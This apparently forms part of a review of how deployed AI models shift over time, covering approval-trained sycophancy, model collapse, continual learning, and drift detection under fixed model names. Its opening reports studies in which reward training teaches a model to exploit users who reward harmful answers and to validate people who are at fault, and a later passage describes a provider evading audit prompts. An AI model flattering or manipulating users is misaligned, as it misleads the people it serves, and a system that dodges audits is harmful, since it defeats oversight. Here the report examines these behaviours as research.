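The study used only simulated users, and the researchers chose settings in which harmful answers would earn good ratings. They concede that these ratings don't represent real users in general, and that the setting in which users sought advice about a risky decision was unrealistic. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many such users a real service has.

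In a newer study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model in conversation with simulated users. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model couldn't tell which ones. The reward was each user's emotional reaction. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found half of them at fault.

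Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training hardly changed this figure when none of the training users wanted validation, but the figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users who did. The trained models could still tell at-fault posters from the others about as well as before, but they had become more likely to side with posters in both groups.

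Training on approval would have this effect when the model cannot tell what a user wants. Suppose that, among users who are at fault, those who want validation rate support 1 and criticism 0, while the others rate support 0.5 and criticism 0.7. If a share s of these users want validation, supporting everyone earns an average rating of s + 0.5(1 − s), and criticising everyone earns 0.7(1 − s). Support earns more once s is above one in six, even if most of them would rather be told they are at fault.

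Asking for honesty did little to keep the models from becoming more supportive of posters who were at fault. Some test posts ended with a request to say directly if the writer was in the wrong. Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, support for at-fault posters rose by 11 points with this request and 13 points without it.

When the researchers instead told the model each user's goal during training, it targeted particular users, as in the 2024 experiments. It supported users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of other users. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard tests of flattery and empathy mostly missed the model's general shift toward supporting users more readily.

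They then examined six usable models that other developers had released after training them to be empathetic. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six models supported them more often than their base models did. This is weaker evidence, because the models also differed from their base models in training data and method, and one of the two models the researchers had singled out in advance didn't clearly show the effect. Still, it suggests that the mix of users can shape a model's character without anyone choosing it.

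### Training on text that models wrote

A model's output can influence its successors through users' reactions, or because the successors train on the output itself, as OpenAI's models did with the goblins. Developers can do this by accident when they train on web pages that contain model-written text.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the sites that other important sites link to most, and reached 27.5% on the least connected sites.

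The best-known warning about this comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe "model collapse", in which each generation of models learns from the output of the one before and gradually loses touch with the original data. Rare things disappear first. If a fact appears in one text in 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 texts for its successor, the chance that none of them contains the fact is

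(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A later model trained only on those texts could not recover it. Other errors also accumulate, because each model's text contains new mistakes as well as ones it learned from earlier models' text.

The researchers trained a small Meta model, with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled account of churches. From the same passage, the ninth generation after it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they also trained each new generation on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

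Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new web pages are added to old ones rather than replacing them. They trained series of small language models on children's stories in two ways. Later models got steadily worse when each model's output replaced the earlier stories, but the error stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier text. Making the replacement set larger only slowed the decline, so the benefit came from keeping the original text.

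They also worked out the mathematics for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Suppose that each generation's fresh errors add 1 unit to the total if they make up the whole training set. With replacement, the total after n generations is n, which grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data by generation n. Its contribution shrinks with the square of that share, so the total is

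1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

The experimental results were less clear-cut than the formula. With a model that generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so strictly speaking the language experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it.

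Researchers still disagree about how well human text protects models from collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that a small, fixed share of human text may not be enough to prevent it, and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

Some of the dispute is about how to define collapse. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if it does significantly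 worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could have collapsed even if its error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions of model collapse depend on developers deleting all their old data, which nobody does. That seems right for now, since developers can keep their older collections of web pages, and about three-quarters of pages in 2026 had no detectable AI text. A more realistic concern is that a model can lose uncommon facts, dialects or styles even as it gets better on average. Visokay and colleagues add that older models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones. A developer who wants to foresee the next model's habits may therefore have to study the output of the last few models, including those of competitors.

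### Does any widely used model learn continuously?

As of mid-2026, no widely used model seems to have updated its weights continuously from individual conversations. The nearest known example is Composer, which Cursor updates every few hours. Cursor pools the reactions of many users and tests each new version before releasing it, so a programmer's correction doesn't change the model immediately.

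One technical obstacle to continual learning is that training a model on something new can overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models. The article also quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

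IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy for forgetting. Developers can mix old examples in with the new ones, limit how much the weights that matter most for earlier skills can change, or add new parts to the network for new skills. Google has built a prototype called Hope, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others hardly at all. Hope did better than a standard transformer on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says these results don't solve the problem.

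Goodhart also gives a commercial reason for keeping weights fixed. Customers trust a model partly because, as he puts it, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that learned from each user could behave differently for each, making it harder to keep secure and consistent. The manipulation experiments suggest another danger, since a model that adapts to one person's approval could learn that person's weaknesses.

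Continual learning may also turn out to be unnecessary. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why some people think so. Employees often need six months to become useful, but a model with a long enough context could perhaps hold six months of work in it and never need new weights. Patel himself thinks AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data by not learning from how people use their models.

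Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations or kinds of work. Programmers at an organisation would share one set of weights with their colleagues, but not with every other customer. Tests on one organisation's version would be less useful for predicting how another's behaves.

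## Whether a model under one name stays the same

A company can change almost everything behind a chatbot while keeping its name. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a service behaves under the same name. New weights are one cause, but several of the best-documented cases happened while the weights stayed fixed.

### What a dated version fixes

Businesses usually access a model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. Many AI companies offer dated versions through it, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and customers expect a dated name to keep referring to the same model.

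| What can change | Does a dated version fix it? |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the weights) | Yes, until the company retires that version |
| System prompt | Only where customers write their own |
| Filters on requests and answers | No |
| Routing | It should fix which model answers, but not which server |
| Numerical precision | Not necessarily |
| Serving software and hardware | No |

A provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, with fewer digits. This changes every weight slightly. Companies that host open-weight models have the most freedom to choose the precision, since anyone can download the same weights and run them differently.

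People who use a chatbot's website or app generally get whatever version the company is currently serving.

### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, denied it on 13 July and offered an explanation: "When you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before" (Digital Trends, 2023).

Six days later, a study appeared that seemed to prove the users right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the two versions, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

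Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite numbers, which have smaller factors. The March version almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. Neither version seemed to work out whether a number was prime. The March version would list the divisors it needed to check, then give an answer without dividing by any of them. They concluded that GPT-4's habit of answering had changed, but that it had not lost an ability. They argue that further training often changes how a model tends to respond, while its underlying capabilities stay much the same.

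Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to a revised version in October 2023. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the new set.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

GPT-3.5 went the other way, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The fall from 84% to 51% still looks like a lost skill, but a change in the model's habits could also explain it. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only those and called everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with factors below 30 to rule out this shortcut.

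The model indisputably changed how it responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. In March it wrote out its steps, averaging 638 characters. In June it averaged 4, usually just the answer. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, perhaps because that version started by checking whether the number was even, but it made no real difference to the June version's accuracy.

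The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered also fell, from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had started adding text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. A person can ignore the extra text, but software that runs the answer directly will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this kind of drift makes it hard to build reliable products, and noted that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months.

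Welinder may have been right about many of the complaints, since few users keep old answers to compare with new ones. But heavier use can't explain why two versions gave different answers to identical prompts. On 20 July OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even as most measures improved. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, and thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

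The study is weaker evidence about whether a model changes while its name stays the same, because the March and June versions had different dates and customers could still choose between them. It shows what can happen when a service moves from one version to the next.

### Faults in the servers

Claude users had similar complaints in August 2025, and this time Anthropic found the causes. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three faults in the systems that run the model, none of which involved new weights.

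From 5 August, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for very long contexts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how requests were spread across servers, and this unintentionally raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

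The second was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third problem began with a compiler (the program that translates code for the chips), which converted some steps of Anthropic's token probability calculation from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. The steps could then produce different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes excluded from selection. Engineers had patched one form of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they removed the patch, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed another bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

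The misrouting also depended on where customers bought access, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 80% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of all requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 points, and if it affects 16%, by 3.2 points. If a developer tests 1,000 questions before the fault and another 1,000 after it, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so even the 3.2-point drop in the worst hour wouldn't stand out clearly.

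Users noticed the problems, but their reports contradicted each other, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this, though the three faults are enough to explain the kinds of problems users described.

### Edited instructions

An edit to the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour within hours. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, including in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt that Grok used on the social network X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

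Whoever made the unauthorized edit to Grok bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and The Decoder (2025) reports that it has since published Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can use these to spot an edit, provided the published prompts are the ones in use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three such incidents with Grok in 2025. xAI attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

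Well-meant edits can also do damage. In spring 2026 users again complained about Claude Code, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze.
- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software do this at every later turn instead of once, so the model kept losing its reasons for what it had already done.
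- On 16 April it told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more.

Several weeks of testing had found no problems with the word limits. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the limits.

None of the three changes affected the API. A programmer using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code saw a decline, but a business that called the same model directly did not, so the two could have disagreed about whether "Claude" had got worse and both been right.

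InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, documented the decline by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms match closely.

### Detecting a change from outside

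Laurenzo had thousands of saved sessions. Researchers have developed cheaper tests that need only short answers to fixed prompts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, such as one from a provider and one from weights they run themselves. They use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

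Here a and a′ are answers from the first set, b and b′ are answers from the second, and E means an average over pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If two answers from the same set match at 20 positions on average, and answers from different sets match at 16, the discrepancy is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To see whether 8 could be due to chance, the researchers can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the discrepancy is 8 or more.

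With about ten answers per prompt, this test typically detected quantised or watermarked models 77% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At that rate, one or two false alarms would be expected by chance.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more sceptical. In its experiments with smaller models, the test detected a quantised version less than 20% of the time. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model, apparently because providers use different serving software, and regards these as false alarms. The differences don't show that a provider has swapped the model, but they matter to a customer whose program depends on the exact output.

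Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the chosen token. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues used them to watch 189 services from ten providers for over four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token. They then calculated

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in two successive sets of 24 readings. They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

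They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None was in OpenAI's 19 services, which included a dated version of GPT-4o. At the average rate across all providers, OpenAI would have had about six. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable, although a one-token test wouldn't detect a new filter and the strict threshold would miss small changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

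Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If d is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

If two tokens have the same score, each has a probability of 50%. Suppose a tiny change to the weights raises one score by 0.01. That token's probability rises to only 50.2% at temperature 1, but to 99.995% at temperature 0.001. If the scores had been one point apart, the same change would have had no visible effect at the lower temperature.

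Such prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and saw lasting changes in 8. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had publicly logged the cause of one change. On 29 January 2026 it had begun answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents a year per service.

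A provider could defeat these tests by recognising their short, unusual prompts and answering them with the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but its test requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

### Variation during one release

These tests detect that something changed, but not whether the change matters to users. OpenAI's data on real conversations come closer to showing that. Williams and colleagues found in these data that the median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger within a release than between successive releases. Above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between releases, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models.

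OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each release, and users' requests changed too. Chance probably also contributed to the differences between weeks. The study's 1.3 million conversations come to roughly 40,000 a week if they were evenly spread. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would then appear about four times a week, with a random error of about two, so its measured rate could easily double or halve when nothing had changed. The differences between weeks therefore do not show that a model's weights matter less than the week in which someone measures it.

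### Telling the causes apart

An observer who suspects drift can rule out causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Send the same prompts many times now and again later | The two periods differ no more than two random halves of one period |
| Different users | Send a fixed set of saved prompts | The answers stay the same while failures in real traffic rise |
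| A changed service | Compare the app with the API, or one host with another | Only one of them changes |
| Changed weights | Run the old and new weights on the same servers with the same instructions | The difference remains |

A user can also test Welinder's explanation with saved prompts. If someone who can't see the dates judges the old and new answers equally good, the user has probably just become harder to please.

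Outsiders can make the first three comparisons for any service they can access, but for a closed model only the company can make the fourth. A difference between the app and the API is good evidence of a changed product. If both change together, the cause could be new weights or a fault in shared servers, and the tests by Chauvin and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated users' complaints that its coding agent had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how engineers moved all staff onto the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 settings that could vary between users, and linked each complaint to the hardware that had handled the user's request. They then tested each type of hardware, every recent version of the program, and two months of prompt changes.

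The prompt changes had done no harm. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team retired it. A bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model, but these made no difference.

Part of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a session nearly fills the context, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. More sessions were reaching that point, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Users were also connecting more outside tools. The team concluded that several small faults had combined with changes in use, and found no single large fault.
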